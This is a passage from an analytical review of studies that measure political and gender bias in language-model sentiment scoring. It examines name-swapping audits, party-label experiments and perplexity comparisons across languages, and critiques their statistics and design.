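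Trump had the lowest average in this study (−0.87), followed by Silvio Berlusconi (−0.63), Le Pen (−0.52), and Vladimir Zhirinovsky and Viktor Yanukovych (both −0.45). Hitler isn't among the lowest five, so he was presumably not on the list. The 269 right and far-right politicians still averaged −0.052, while left, centre-left and centrist politicians averaged +0.040. Even if the five lowest scorers were all on the right or far right, which is doubtful for Yanukovych, excluding them would only raise that average to −0.042.

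The study also makes the Le Pen example look less important. Its prompts had either no examples or examples with "X" in place of the name, and Le Pen still came third from the bottom.

### Famous names matter more than alignment

The gap between the two political groups in the newer study is 0.092, which Elbouanani and colleagues report as an effect of *d* = 0.96. As in the Polish audit, the gap is small but *d* is large. This *d* implies that politicians' scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.1 within the groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random politician from the left or centre outscores a random one from the right about three times in four.

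Trump's score and Joe Biden's (+0.37) differ by 1.24, more than thirteen times the average gap between left and right. Most of the 984 politicians must therefore have scores near zero, while a few famous ones have scores far from it. This matters because political texts mention party leaders much more often than backbenchers. For a researcher comparing posts about Trump with posts about Biden, the average gap would badly understate the bias from the models' associations with those two names. This is a reason to weight politicians by how often the training texts mentioned them, as the Polish researchers did.

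The result also varies with the task. On policy intent, where the labels were "public good", "populism" and "lobbying", far-right politicians averaged −0.131 and everyone else +0.017. On leadership, far-right politicians scored slightly higher than the rest, at +0.017 against −0.003. A model can apparently associate a politician with populism without associating them with bad leadership, so a test on one task doesn't show how the model will behave on another.

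These biases did little harm to overall accuracy. F1 was lowest for sentences naming Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, at 0.03 below average. The models gave Navalny the second most positive score, so their extra mistakes about him came from favouring him.

### Do the models know who belongs together?

In the 2025 study, Elbouanani and colleagues also compared politicians by the full pattern of labels they received. Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz, both social democrats, had a similarity of 0.92 on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. Biden and Kamala Harris scored 0.90, and the left-wingers Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Jeremy Corbyn scored 0.89. The researchers conclude that the models have an internal representation of the political landscape.

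These numbers need a baseline, because a sentence full of praise gets a positive label for almost anyone, so any two politicians will have fairly similar patterns. A stronger reason to doubt that the numbers reflect politics is that the most similar pairs in the newer study shared a first name, such as Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar. Another pair, Brian Stanley and Brian Burston, scored 0.973, although Stanley sat in the Irish parliament for the left-wing Sinn Féin and Burston entered the Australian senate for the right-wing One Nation. For little-known politicians, the models seem to respond more to the sound or origin of a name than to politics.

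That would also help to explain why the gaps between alignments are so small on average, because a model can't favour or penalise a politician for their party if it has no information about who they are.

### Languages and model sizes

The bias was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Llama 3-70B, Qwen-72B, Aya-Expanse-32B and GPT-4o-mini scored the far right below the left in every language, though the caveat about GPT-4o-mini's duplicated table applies here. The small models were less consistent. Mistral-7B showed no significant difference between any two political alignments in Chinese or Arabic, and neither did Qwen-7B in Arabic. Llama 3-8B showed no significant bias against the far right in Arabic.

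One possible reason is that the models understand some languages less well. Random mistakes make real differences between groups look smaller, so a model that labels Arabic sentences badly will look less biased in Arabic. This fits Mistral-7B, whose F1 with nine examples was 0.69 in English and 0.53 in Arabic. It doesn't fit Llama 3-8B, which showed less bias in Arabic even though it was slightly more accurate in Arabic (0.63) than in English (0.59). Weaker associations with names in Arabic script could explain both cases, but neither study tests this.

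Aya-Expanse-32B was the exception, showing stronger bias in Arabic, Russian and Chinese than the other models did. Cohere built it for multilingual use and trained it largely on text translated from English and other well-resourced languages. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the translated text kept the associations of the English originals. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model that differs from the others in several ways.

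Larger models were more biased in both pairs compared. Qwen-72B and Llama 3-70B had wider gaps between political alignments than Qwen-7B and Llama 3-8B, and Qwen-72B's labels also agreed more across languages than Qwen-7B's. Two pairs of models are little evidence for a general rule. The newer study, which includes Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, also found more bias in larger models, but the effect was small (*d* = 0.29) and the figure also covers countries and companies. One exception was the untuned version of Qwen3-14B, which was among the most biased models in the set.

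The most likely explanation is that a larger model stores more information about more people. It can link a member of parliament to a nationalist party, and that party to what journalists write about it. If so, the same information makes the model both more useful and more biased, and choosing a more capable model won't remove the bias.

In the newer study, Elbouanani and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. They found less bias after tuning (*d* = 0.09), and slightly more in Qwen3 than in Qwen2.5 (*d* = 0.05). Both effects are well below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible.

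### Party labels as a measure of ideology

Both studies take a politician's alignment from their party, and the party's alignment from Wikidata, where many parties have several labels. The 2025 study gives the labels values from −3 for far left to +3 for far right, averages them and rounds away from zero. Emmanuel Macron's party, Renaissance, has the labels centre-left, centre and centre-right, which average to 0, so it counts as centrist. A party with the labels right-wing and far-right averages 2.5, so it counts as far right. The researchers rounded this way to fill the sparse groups at the ends of the spectrum. The far-right group therefore includes some politicians whose parties are on the border between right and far right, which probably makes its average less extreme than a stricter definition would.

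A label also hides differences between people in the same party, and between countries. The groups also differ in gender balance, with men making up about 90% of the far-right politicians but 75% of the whole list. When the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones that kept each politician's gender, birth year and country, most of the difference between alignments disappeared, so these characteristics can't be its main cause. But this test doesn't separate the effect of ideology from that of reputation. Trump, Berlusconi and Le Pen have all had prominent legal troubles, and Yanukovych fled his country after mass protests. The low scores of such politicians may reflect news coverage of their conduct as much as their ideology.

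### Sentences that don't suit everyone

The sentences in the 2025 study come from European journalism, and some fit one kind of politician better than another. One selected sentence describes the damage that José Manuel Barroso's decision to meet the dictator of Uzbekistan did to the European Union's reputation. This makes sense for Barroso, who was president of the European Commission, but not for a Brazilian governor. Another selected sentence is about a recommendation that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties, which no politician born after 1945 could have been involved in.

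Such sentences add noise to every group, but they produce a false political gap only if they suit one alignment better than another. That could easily happen with a sentence about a government, a trade union or a border. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) gives some idea of how common the problem can be. It attributes the same anonymised Spanish posts to three party leaders, so it swaps the speaker rather than the target. A simple keyword rule flagged 46% of the posts as implausible for at least one of the three, and it missed more cases than it caught. News sentences about a politician probably contain fewer clues to who it is than posts written by one, but nobody can check all 450 sentences against 1,319 names.

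The artificial sentences in the newer study avoid this problem. To see whether they give realistic results, the researchers compared them with real news sentences, including some from MAD-TSC. The correlation between politicians' scores in the two sets was between 0.70 and 0.98, depending on the model and language. For American tweets about politicians, it was between 0.59 and 0.95. So the ranking of politicians stays mostly the same when European news sentences are replaced with invented sentences or tweets, but the correlation doesn't show whether the gaps between politicians' scores are equally large.

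### Models released in 2026

The seven models in the 2025 study date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest in the follow-up, Qwen3, came out in April 2025. The follow-up left out GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Nobody appears to have published a name-swapping sentiment test of the models released in 2026, so the results describe older systems such as GPT-4o-mini. The trend toward more bias in larger models comes from only two families of open models, and developers have changed much besides size, so it is a weak basis for predicting more bias in today's larger models.

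*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) is the closest recent work, but it addresses a different question. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini Flash 3.6 and a Mistral chatbot rated 40 actions by American presidents twice a day for 30 days, on a scale from −5 (great long-term harm to the country) to +5 (great benefit). The average rating was +2.65 for Barack Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for Trump's in his first term and −2.95 for Trump's in his second.

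All the chatbots ranked the four administrations in the same order, and two of them gave opposite signs to the same action only about 4% of the time. This agreement shows that the judgments are stable, and Vasilyev presents it as evidence that they are robust, but chatbots with the same bias would agree just as well. Because each president took different actions, the gaps between administrations could come from the actions, the names, or both. Giving the chatbots the same description of an action under different presidents' names would separate the two effects, at least for actions that any of the presidents could have taken.

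## Separating gender from party

Every American president has been a man, so a test that swaps presidents' names can't show whether a model treats women differently. Longer lists of politicians have a milder version of this problem. Women make up a quarter of the 1,319 politicians in the 2025 study by Elbouanani and colleagues but only a tenth of the far-right ones. Balancing the list by gender as well as by country and alignment would have required discarding a large part of the data.

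If women are unevenly spread across parties, a gender effect can look like a party effect. Suppose a model scores women *g* points higher than men and has no party bias at all. The gap between two parties' averages is then

false party gap = *g* × (share of women in party A − share of women in party B)

If one party is 40% women, the other is 10% women and the gender effect *g* is 5 points, the false gap between the parties is 1.5 points. Likewise, a model that penalises only one party will seem to penalise whichever gender is more common there than in the other party. A regression on both party and gender can separate the two effects, provided that several parties have both men and women.

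### Two women in the Polish audit

The Polish audit doesn't meet this condition, because its only women, Beata Szydło and Elżbieta Witek, both belonged to the United Right. Plisiecki and colleagues estimate that the women scored higher than the coalition's men by 9.77 points for bare names, 10.10 in neutral sentences and 1.88 in charged ones. The first two estimates are larger than any of the party gaps, but very imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 2.4 to 17.1 points for bare names, −0.1 to 20.3 for neutral sentences and −1.0 to 4.8 for charged ones.

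This result could depend heavily on one woman's score. The two women had only about ten mentions in the training texts between them, and the published tables don't show how many each had. Suppose they had five each and both names scored about 55. If one had scored 45, like her male colleagues, the coefficient for bare names would have been 4.9 instead of 9.8, only 1.4 standard errors from zero. If one woman had nine of the ten mentions, the coefficient would mostly reflect the model's score for her name. Witek's surname also complicates the result, because it is a common short form of the man's name Witold.

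People also wrote about the women less often than about men like Kaczyński. When the researchers retrained the model without the texts that named the politicians, the men's predicted score for bare names rose by about 4 points, while the women's rose only from about 55 to 56. So part of the apparent gender gap may be a penalty that the model learned for frequently mentioned men of the governing coalition but not for two rarely mentioned women.

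### Why gender still changes the party results

Gender alone explains little of the variation in the bare-name scores (R² = 0.109, with a p-value of about 0.13 from a standard F-test). Adding gender to the regression on party raises R² by 0.17, more than gender explains alone, because the two women are then compared only with men of the United Right. Their lead over those men is nearly 10 points, compared with about 8 points over all the men, who include the higher-scoring opposition.

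Adding a gender term also raises each of the four party gaps by about 0.36 points. Without that term, the reference group, United Right, includes the coalition's women, who raise its average from 45.40 to 45.76. The shift is small because the women account for under 4% of the coalition's mentions. If every politician counted equally, two women among about a dozen United Right politicians would shift the party gaps by roughly 1.6 points.

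With the gender term included, the party gaps are exactly what a regression on the men alone would give. The term absorbs the women's average, so a different score for Szydło would change the gender coefficient but not the party gaps. This is reassuring about the size of the gaps, but less so about the significance test. The permutation p-value for bare names is 0.051 with party alone and 0.008 with gender added, so the stronger result depends heavily on two people. A permutation test on the 20 men, with party as the only predictor, would be easier to interpret.

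### Invented names

Invented names avoid most of these problems because they aren't tied to a party. Elbouanani and colleagues ran a control test with names made up by GPT-4, in which women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01. This gap of 0.04 means the labels differ by one step in about 18 of the 450 sentences. It is too small to explain the far right's low scores, because a group with 10% women instead of 25% would average only 0.006 lower.

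Nine of the ten highest-scoring invented names are women's. The ten lowest include three Vladimirs and two Borises, and some of the ten have political associations. Boris Gromov is also the name of a real Soviet general who later governed the Moscow region, and "Reginald Tyndall" shares a surname with the founder of the British National Party. The models also gave lower scores to Russian and other non-Western names, so if fewer of the women came from those countries, country explains some of the 0.04 difference. Generating one man's name and one woman's name for every country and birth year would remove this effect.

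The pronouns in the sentences change along with the names, so the models could be reacting to either or both. A Polish test in *Is the GPT model suitable for sentiment analysis?* (Statistics in Transition, 2026) tried to separate names from grammar. Choczyńska had GPT-4o-mini rate made-up economic headlines from −5 to +5. Some headlines named a fictional Jan Nowak or Anna Kowalska, for example as the minister opening a power plant. In others, only the grammatical form of a word such as "minister" showed the person's gender. A third group referred to men or women directly.

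Grammatical gender made no significant difference. According to the article's text, positive headlines scored higher with the woman's name, but its table gives 3.81 for women and 4.09 for men. The difference is just significant (p ≈ 0.04), but its direction is unclear. Both the text and the table show that negative headlines scored lower when they referred to women directly, at −2.93 against −2.73 for men.

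Choczyńska concludes that the model is biased against men, while calling the effects minuscule. Even if the text is right about the names, this doesn't follow, because good news would score higher and bad news lower when it concerned women. That would be a stronger reaction to women rather than a preference for them. These two effects are also the only significant results among eight tests. With only one fictional name for each gender, the tests can't distinguish a reaction to women from a reaction to "Anna Kowalska".

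### The words models put next to a name

Gender bias can also be measured without test sentences. In *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*, Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023) took the names of about 250,000 politicians from Wikidata and had language models predict a missing word beside each name in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used five families of English models (BERT, BERTweet, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet) and three multilingual families (multilingual BERT, XLM and XLM-RoBERTa). They kept the most likely adjectives and verbs and reduced them to their dictionary forms, so that a feminine ending would not by itself tie a word to women.

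To measure how closely a word goes with a gender, they used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, gender) = log [ p(word | gender) / p(word) ]

PMI is zero if a word is as common for a gender as for politicians in general. "Blonde" has a PMI of 1.7 for women and −2.2 for men. Because the English list has 4.6 men for every woman, a word that the models generate only for women would have a PMI of about 1.7, while one they generate only for men would have a PMI of 0.2. "Capitalist" therefore has a PMI of only 0.2 for men, even though the models hardly ever produced it for women (−3.4). Low values for men don't mean the models have weaker associations with them.

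The researchers then counted how many of the 100 adjectives most strongly tied to each gender were negative. In English, the words tied to men were more often negative, but this doesn't hold across languages. Adding up the coefficients in their analysis gives these estimates for multilingual BERT:

| Language | Negative share, words tied to men | Negative share, words tied to women |
|---|---|---|
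| Arabic | 31.0% | 32.7% |
| Chinese | 27.9% | 27.1% |
| English | 40.1% | 30.2% |
| French | 33.4% | 38.9% |
| Hindi | 29.9% | 34.6% |
| Russian | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| Spanish | 27.9% | 29.4% |

English is the exception, and French and Hindi have clear gaps in the other direction. The article's coefficients show this for French, although its text at one point groups French with English. Even in English, the result depends on the model. Among the English-only models, ALBERT's negative shares are 39.0% for men and 28.4% for women, while RoBERTa's are 29.8% and 28.5%.

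Stańczak and colleagues did not control for party. The words they found tied to men include "fascist" and "bolshevik", and their list of politicians includes earlier generations, when nearly all politicians were men. Some of the negative words may therefore reflect the political movements these men led rather than their gender. The researchers did compare politicians born before and after the baby boom and found no significant pattern, which is some evidence that the historical period doesn't explain the result.

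Many of the positive words tied to women are compliments on appearance, such as "beautiful" and "lovely". A sentiment lexicon counts them as favourable, but they don't suggest that a model associates women with being good at politics.

### What people write about men and women

Models learn from human writing, so they may pick up a gender bias if people write more positively about one gender. In *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2022) collected about 10 million comments from 2018 and 2019. They replaced the politicians' names with a placeholder so that the names could not affect the sentiment scores.

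Among comments about only one politician, those about men averaged 0.325 and those about women 0.314, as scored with a word list that rates valence from 0 to 1. The standard deviation was 0.204, so *d* is about 0.05, which is negligible. The difference is highly statistically significant only because the sample has more than eight million comments. With a trained classifier, the difference was in the same direction, and the odds of a positive label were 1.17 times as high for comments about men.

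The classifier's results change when the comments are split by forum. On left-leaning forums, the odds of a positive label were lower for men than for women (odds ratio 0.87). On r/the_Donald, a pro-Trump forum that Reddit later banned, the odds were higher for men (1.34), and on other right-leaning forums there was no significant difference.

Party could easily produce this pattern. Nearly 90% of the comments were about politicians born in the United States, and about five in six women in the Congress elected in 2018 were Democrats. A forum that praises Democrats will therefore seem to favour women. Trump alone accounts for about a quarter of all mentions of men in the data, so a forum devoted to him will seem to favour men. (The word list gives a different picture, with no gap on left-leaning forums and the largest one, still only *d* = 0.12, on the right-leaning forums where the classifier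 found none.)

Marjanovic and colleagues found much larger differences in things that valence doesn't measure. Commenters used the surname alone for men 70% of the time and for women 22% of the time. They called women by their first names in 25% of mentions, compared with 2% for men. Of the 100 words most strongly tied to women, 19 were about the body, compared with 3 of the 100 most strongly tied to men.

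### Why the directions differ

These results conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. The Reddit study measures how people write about real politicians, whose party and conduct affect what people say. Invented names remove most of that history and leave the model's response to a gendered name. Stańczak and colleagues measure associations with real names, which mix gender, ideology and reputation. A model could easily score an unknown woman's name slightly more positively and still have learned from hostile posts about a particular female politician.

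The gaps are also small enough for minor choices to reverse them. On a 100-point scale, women score about 2 points higher with the invented names, while men score about 1 point higher with the Reddit comments. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's test with ordinary first names, more systems favoured women than men on valence, but the RoBERTa model that Seshadri and colleagues tested mostly favoured men. The Polish estimate of nearly 10 points is far outside this range, which is another reason to suspect that it reflects two particular names.

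### A design that could separate them

A better audit would pair each woman with a man from the same party who has held a similar office and appears about as often in the training texts. Szydło could be paired with Mateusz Morawiecki, who succeeded her as prime minister, and Witek with Marek Kuchciński, who preceded her as speaker of the lower house. The other coalitions would need similar pairs. The audit should also test surnames alone and first names alone, since the Reddit results suggest that a model may have learned about many women mainly through their first names.

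The regression would then need an interaction between party and gender. For politician *i* of party *p* in sentence *j*,

scoreᵢⱼ = β₀ + party effectₚ + γ · woman + δₚ · woman + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the deviations of individual politicians and sentences, as in the earlier mixed model. The gap between women and men is γ in the reference party, where δₚ is zero, and γ + δₚ in each other party. The published Polish regression assumes that every δₚ is zero. If a model gave women lower scores only in right-wing parties, or only in governing parties, the difference would show up in the interaction terms δₚ.

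Testing whether the gender gap differs between parties takes a lot of data. Suppose an audit compares two parties, and scores within each group vary with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, roughly as they do for bare names in the Polish audit. For an 80% chance of detecting an average gender gap of 3 points, the audit would need about 11 women and 11 men from each party. For the same chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the two parties' gender gaps, it would need about 43 women and 43 men from each. Close matching would reduce these numbers somewhat, but even the 1,319-name list probably has fewer than 20 far-right women.

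Inventing politicians would be easier than finding suitable real ones. Polish surnames like Kowalski have a feminine form, so a test could compare "Jan Kowalski, a Konfederacja MP" with "Anna Kowalska, a Konfederacja MP", and repeat this for every party with dozens of names. Party and gender would then be unrelated in the data. The test would measure how party labels and gendered names affect the model's sentiment scores, but not what the model has learned about any real politician.

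## Results in other languages and with party labels

Two studies added party labels to texts and checked whether this changed language models' ratings. One used Polish economic headlines and the other German-language statements from Austrian election manifestos. Party labels avoid the oddities of individual names, but a label also gives information about the speaker's views, so it is less obvious that a model should ignore it.

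### Polish economic headlines

Choczyńska, who tested for gender bias with the fictional names Jan Nowak and Anna Kowalska, also had GPT-4o-mini rate economic headlines that mentioned parties and countries, on a scale from −5 to +5. The scores did not depend on which party a headline named or on whether that party was on the left or the right. But they were more extreme for the ruling party than for the opposition, with higher scores for good news and lower scores for bad news.

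This stretches the scores away from zero rather than lowering them all by the same amount, but it can still distort a comparison between parties. Suppose the model multiplies scores for the ruling party by 1.1. If good and bad news balance out, the average stays at zero. But if 70% of the headlines are bad news at −3 and 30% are good news at +3, the opposition averages −1.20 and the ruling party −1.32, although the news about them was the same.

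Some stretching may be reasonable, because a tax rise is more likely to happen when a governing party announces it than when the opposition proposes it. In the Polish audit, the governing coalition's men scored lowest in every kind of text. Being in government could also explain that result, but there the effect ran in only one direction.

The lack of a significant left–right difference is surprising, because Elbouanani and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favoured left-wing politicians in other languages. The model may have weaker associations with Polish parties than with famous politicians. A name is also less likely to affect the rating of a headline about clearly good or bad economic news. The non-significant result doesn't establish that the difference is zero.

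Country names had a much larger effect than parties or gender. The same sentence got consistently different scores depending on the country it mentioned. Different scores are justified for some headlines, because a country can change the meaning of economic news (5% inflation would be good news in Turkey but bad news in Switzerland), but not for others. UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of research at the University of Zurich, describes a similar effect, with language models rating identical texts lower when the prompt attributed them to a Chinese author.

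A country bias can also turn into a party bias. If a model gives lower scores to texts that mention Russia, a party that talks about Russia more often will seem more negative, even if the model has no associations with the party itself.

### Party labels on Austrian statements

In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) gave four language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B) the 200 immigration statements that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had used with human coders. Each model labelled every statement in five versions, one for each of the four parties and one with no party. The researchers repeated this ten times and kept the most common label, which left 4,000 labels.

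They analysed these with an ordered logistic regression. It places each statement on a hidden line from anti- to pro-immigration and uses two cut-points to divide the line into negative, neutral and positive. A party label moves the statement along the line by an amount β. With the upper cut-point at 0.33 and a β of 0.56 for the Greens,

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.33 − 0.56)) ≈ 0.557

With no label, β is zero and the probability is 0.418, so the Greens' label adds 13.9 percentage points. The same calculation gives the other figures:

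| Party label | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 25.7% | 32.5% |
| Greens | 55.7% | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| SPÖ (centre-left) | 48.5% | 24.6% | 26.9% |
| ÖVP (centre-right) | 39.7% | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| FPÖ (radical right) | 25.9% | 24.3% | 49.8% |

Adding the FPÖ's label raises the share of statements classified as negative by 17.2 points. The share of the same 200 statements classified as positive differs by about 30 points between the Greens' label and the FPÖ's.

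Vallejo Vera and Driggers stress that the two centrist labels affected the models but not the human coders. This is convincing for the SPÖ but less so for the ÖVP, whose label moved the models by only about 2 points. That effect was significant only when the regression allowed for differences between statements, and the human estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size on the coders.

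The party label affects some statements much more than others. In a regression that allows for differences between statements, β for the Greens is 2.19 instead of 0.56. For a statement of middling tone, the Greens' label raises the chance of a positive code from 14% to 60%. The average change is much smaller because most statements have a clearer tone and keep the same code when the label is added. In their preprint, Vallejo Vera and Driggers compared the increase of about 46 points for middling statements with 22 points for human coders. The models therefore seem to rely on the label about twice as much as humans do when a statement is unclear, though humans also code less consistently, which makes any effect on them look weaker.

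The models' changes were also more one-sided than the human coders'. With the SPÖ's label, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral codes to positive and none to negative. Human coders changed similar shares in each direction, so their changes largely cancel out in an average.

The models' agreement with the human coders was low overall, and GPT-4o's agreement varied by party. Its Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance) was 0.68 for statements labeled SPÖ and 0.37 for those labeled FPÖ, a difference that a single validation figure would not show.

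### When using the label is sensible

"Negative" in this experiment means opposed to immigration, not critical of the FPÖ, and the party itself might accept the label. The experiment therefore measures the views that models associate with a party, whereas the Polish audit measures how favourably a model scores texts about a politician.

Such assumptions can be useful. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could promise help or threaten deportation. A reader who knows the speaker's party will probably guess better. In odds, the rule for combining the two kinds of evidence is

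final odds = odds from the text × odds from the party

If the text fits both labels equally well and four out of five of the party's statements are pro-immigration, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "positive". If the text alone makes "negative" 20 times as likely as "positive", the same party information reduces this to 5 times, so "negative" is still the right label. A sensible reader therefore relies on the party mainly when the text is unclear, as the models did.

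A second test supports this reading. Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the party labels to 200 other Austrian statements, mostly on less divisive subjects, and found no systematic differences between the parties. If the models simply disliked the FPÖ, its label should have lowered the scores there too. (GPT-3.5 did become more negative when a statement had any party label at all, and GPT-4o less negative.)

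But the models also used the party when the researchers had told them to ignore it. This is an error, because the task was to judge the words alone. The models' assumptions about parties may also be wrong or out of date, and they are hard to inspect. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), a comparison of human and machine labels for political news, found that models without task-specific training exaggerated how strongly sentiment toward a topic indicates an article's ideology. It warns that such a model will fail when a topic becomes less polarised, or when a balanced article doesn't fit the usual pattern.

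Whether to include the speaker's party in the model's input depends mainly on the purpose of the research. Including it probably helps when the aim is the best guess about what one speaker meant. But a study of whether the Greens and the FPÖ talk differently about immigration should leave it out, because the results would partly reflect the model's existing associations with each party. If the FPÖ softened its language, the model's labels might barely change.

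The experiment can't show how often the party label leads to a wrong answer in practice, because most statements carried the label of a party that hadn't written them. A better test would have models classify statements with and without the true party's name, and compare both sets of answers with the judgment of experts who had read the whole manifesto.

None of this excuses a party effect in neutral sentences, where the party gives no useful information.

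### Forced choices in the United States and India

*Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger figures, with "bias rates" of 98.3% for neutral prompts and 96.8% for adversarial ones. All six researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety tools, so they have a commercial interest in finding problems, but their definition of bias is a bigger concern.

The researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, two Claude models and two Mistral models pairs of sentences that differed only in the politician or party named, and asked which sentence was more logically plausible. The pairs used the names of six American presidents, five Indian prime ministers, and parties from both countries. The researchers asked each question three times. They counted a response as biased if the model chose one of the two names all three times, and as unbiased if it refused at least once.

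The bias rate is therefore the share of questions that a model was willing to answer. A model that chose by tossing a coin would score 100%. The small difference between the two kinds of prompt means only that models refused slightly more often when the question was, for example, who had organised ethnic cleansing. (The article's figures also vary. Averaging its results for the individual models gives 98.8% and 97.4%.)

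The "neutral" prompts mention traits such as "administrative prowess" and "rampant corruption", so they are not neutral in the sense of the Polish audit. They are neutral only compared with the adversarial prompts, which describe extreme acts of virtue or cruelty.

Across all models, the Democratic Party received 600 positive associations and 43 negative ones, while the Republican Party received 48 positive and 580 negative. Random choices would have split both kinds about evenly between the parties, so the models clearly leaned towards the Democrats.

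These counts don't measure how strong that leaning was. A model that rates one sentence only slightly more plausible than the other may still choose it every time, so a slight preference can give the same 600 to 48 result as a strong one. Some answers are also correct. One topic is "multiple legal indictments", which fits Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and any question about scandal is likely to count against Richard Nixon.

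The Indian results have no such clear direction, because the governing BJP received both the most positive and the most negative associations. This may be partly because the prompts describe things that national governments do, and the Communist Party of India (Marxist), one of the two alternatives, has never led one. Poland's ruling party also received more extreme scores. Among the prime ministers, the models' associations were mostly positive for Atal Bihari Vajpayee, mostly negative for both Gandhis, and about evenly split for Narendra Modi. All the prompts were in English, so the study doesn't test the models in another language.

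### Word associations with the two American parties

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, used word associations instead of sentences or direct questions. Their data covered about 12,000 words, with a hundred responses per word from people and from each of three models, Llama 3, Mistral and Claude Haiku. Each response gave three associations. For people and for each model, they built a network that links words to their associations.

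They then simulated a chain of thought by "activating" the word *democrat* or *republican*. At each step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours, with more going to those it is more strongly associated with. At the end, the researchers compared how much activation had reached nearly 1,000 words for each of eight emotions.

Anger, disgust, fear and sadness were more closely tied to Democrats in Llama 3's network, but to Republicans in the human and Mistral networks. Haiku's network tied these emotions nearly equally to both parties, except for a stronger link between Republicans and fear. Trust was more closely tied to Republicans in all three models' networks, but to Democrats in the human network.

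The result for Llama 3 seems to contradict the name-swapping study, where both Llama 3 models scored left-wing politicians above right-wing ones. But the word-association result depends on how the researchers correct for some words being better connected than others before comparing activations. They can divide by the sum of the values (the L1 norm) or by the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). With the L2 norm, all eight emotions lean towards the same party within each network, so people appear to feel both more joy and more sadness about Republicans.

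Abramski and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the L1 norm partly because its results fit a theory that opposite emotions should go to opposite parties. *Republican* also has other meanings, including an opponent of monarchy, and some of the human data come from Britain. The study is therefore weak evidence that Llama 3 dislikes Democrats, but it does show that a model can look biased in opposite directions under different tests.

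### How well models predict each party's texts

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured something further from sentiment. They tested how well ten models could predict the words in party manifestos and parliamentary speeches, using three collections that together cover 37 languages. Their main measure is perplexity,

perplexity = 2^(average number of bits per token)

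where a token is a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones.

They also ranked five party families by the predictability of their manifestos in ten languages, using a closely related measure, bits per character. A family got 4 points if its texts were the most predictable in a language and 0 if they were the least, so a model that treated the families alike would give each an average of 2. Social democrats averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical-right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. Conservatives averaged between 2.4 and 3.1, higher than both liberals and the more radical left, so the pattern isn't a simple preference for the left.

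Results for speeches in the European Parliament are more mixed. For the largest model, the untuned Llama 3.1-70B, perplexity was 17.7 for the main centre-left group and 17.8 for the main centre-right one, compared with 21.0 for the Greens and 21.7 for members outside any group. But perplexity was only 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, the Eurosceptic group that included Britain's UKIP. This group had one of the three lowest perplexities in every model, which doesn't fit a general disadvantage for the radical right.

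A text can be hard for a model to predict because it has unusual vocabulary or because the training data contained few similar texts. Neither reason implies that the model would score the party's politicians negatively. The study is more relevant to where differences between parties come from. Perplexities before and after instruction tuning were almost perfectly correlated across the European groups (0.97 to 0.99), so the pattern must arise mainly in the initial training.

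Models tended to translate a group's speeches worse when those speeches were harder for the models to predict. This could add errors that differ by party when researchers translate speeches before scoring them. The correlations range from −0.52 to −0.95, but each is based on only eight groups. With so few groups, a correlation has to be at least about 0.74 in either direction to be significant, and fewer than half of the twenty reported values are.

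### Comparing one language with another

Lerner and Yvon's party rankings were similar across languages, but other measures vary more by language. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had models describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgments in the descriptions differed between languages for the same model, and between models from different parts of the world.

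Studies differ on how much the language of a political questionnaire affects a model's results. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test of fifteen models in 33 languages, in which changing the language affected the results more than assigning the model a nationality did, and another study that found very few significant differences. The paper itself cautions that an apparent political shift between generations of models may partly depend on the language of the test.

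Translation can create such differences by itself. Lerner and Yvon point out that machine translation sometimes changes the stance of a question, and that even in one language, a model can answer differently when asked whether it "disagrees or agrees" instead of "agrees or disagrees". A name-swapping test has the same problem. Before claiming that a model is more biased in French than in Arabic, researchers should reword the sentences within each language and measure how much the party gap changes. A difference between the languages is good evidence of a language effect only if it is larger than the changes caused by rewording.

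### The studies side by side

| Study | Language | Model | Test text | Outcome | Statistic | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plisiecki and colleagues | Polish | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 24 names, alone and in 16 sentences | Valence, 0 to 100 | R² of 0.52 to 0.66 | Governing coalition lowest |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | English | Sentiment and toxicity models | Famous names in real comments | Sentiment, −1 to +1; toxicity, 0 to 1 | Score deviation of 0.07 to 0.08 (sentiment) | No party comparison |
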